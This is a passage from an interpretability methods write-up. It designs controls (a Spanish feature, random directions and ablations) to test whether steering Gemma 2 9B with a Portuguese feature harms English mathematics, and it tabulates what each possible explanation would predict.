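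A Spanish feature chosen the same way from the same layer would serve as a control. Related languages share many language neurons, as *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) also notes, and they may share side effects too. If the Spanish feature caused the same side effect as the Portuguese one, the cause would probably not be specific to Portuguese.

The researcher would steer with the Portuguese direction, the Spanish direction and 50 random directions, all scaled to the same length. The strengths could range from a quarter of the Portuguese feature's usual activation to four times it, with both positive and negative signs. Testing only one strength would be risky, as the "we" answers from Gemma 2 2B show.

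The researcher would also try both zeroing the feature's activation and directional ablation. A random direction is too weak a control for directional ablation. Gemma 2 9B's vectors have 3,584 dimensions, so ablating a random direction typically removes a component only about a sixtieth of a vector's length, and ablating the Portuguese direction may remove far more. A fairer control would be to measure the length of the component the Portuguese ablation removes at each token and subtract a random vector of the same length.

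The tasks should exist in both languages, as XWinograd, the pronoun test, already does. The researcher could add 500 school mathematics problems in English with careful Portuguese translations, and score only the final number so that answering in the other language does not lower the score. At 80% accuracy, each mathematics score would have a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a difference of 2 or 3 points would be weak evidence of a real change. It would also help to read some of the answers. At one intervention strength in Qwen3-1.7B, an automatic check for loops and very short outputs found no problems, but Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen counted only 12 of 96 answers as free of heavy repetition.

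If turning up the Portuguese feature harmed English mathematics, the other conditions would help explain why. The table lists the result each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Random directions | Spanish feature turned up | Portuguese feature set to zero | Portuguese direction removed, English problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label too narrow | Little harm | Little harm | Harm wherever the feature is active, including some English problems | Harm on the same problems |
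| Overlap | Little harm | Harm only if it overlaps the same directions | No harm in English | Slight harm |
| Absorption | Little harm | Little harm | Harm to one particular skill, in Portuguese only | Slight harm to the same skill |
| Later layers use the signal | Little harm | Similar mistakes where Spanish has the same convention | Portuguese problems read in the English way | Little harm |
| Any push disturbs | Similar harm at the same strength | Similar harm at the same strength | No harm in English | No more harm than from a random vector of equal length |

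Overlap and absorption predict similar results in English, but the activity of other features can distinguish them. A researcher would look for a general feature, perhaps one for quantities, that is active on the English problems but inactive on their translations. If there is one, adding its direction back after setting the Portuguese feature to zero should correct the Portuguese answers. If the general feature is equally active in both languages, overlap is more likely.

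The result might also be a mixture. Suppose the model solves 85% of the English problems normally, 83% on average with a random direction, 76% with the Spanish feature and 70% with the Portuguese one. Of the 15 points lost with the Portuguese feature, about 2 would come from the size of the push and 7 from something the two languages share. If most of the mistakes in that shared part were misread decimal points, the best explanation would be that later layers use the language signal to read numbers. The remaining 6 points would be specific to Portuguese, and the researcher could look for an overlapping direction, an absorbed concept or a better label to explain them.
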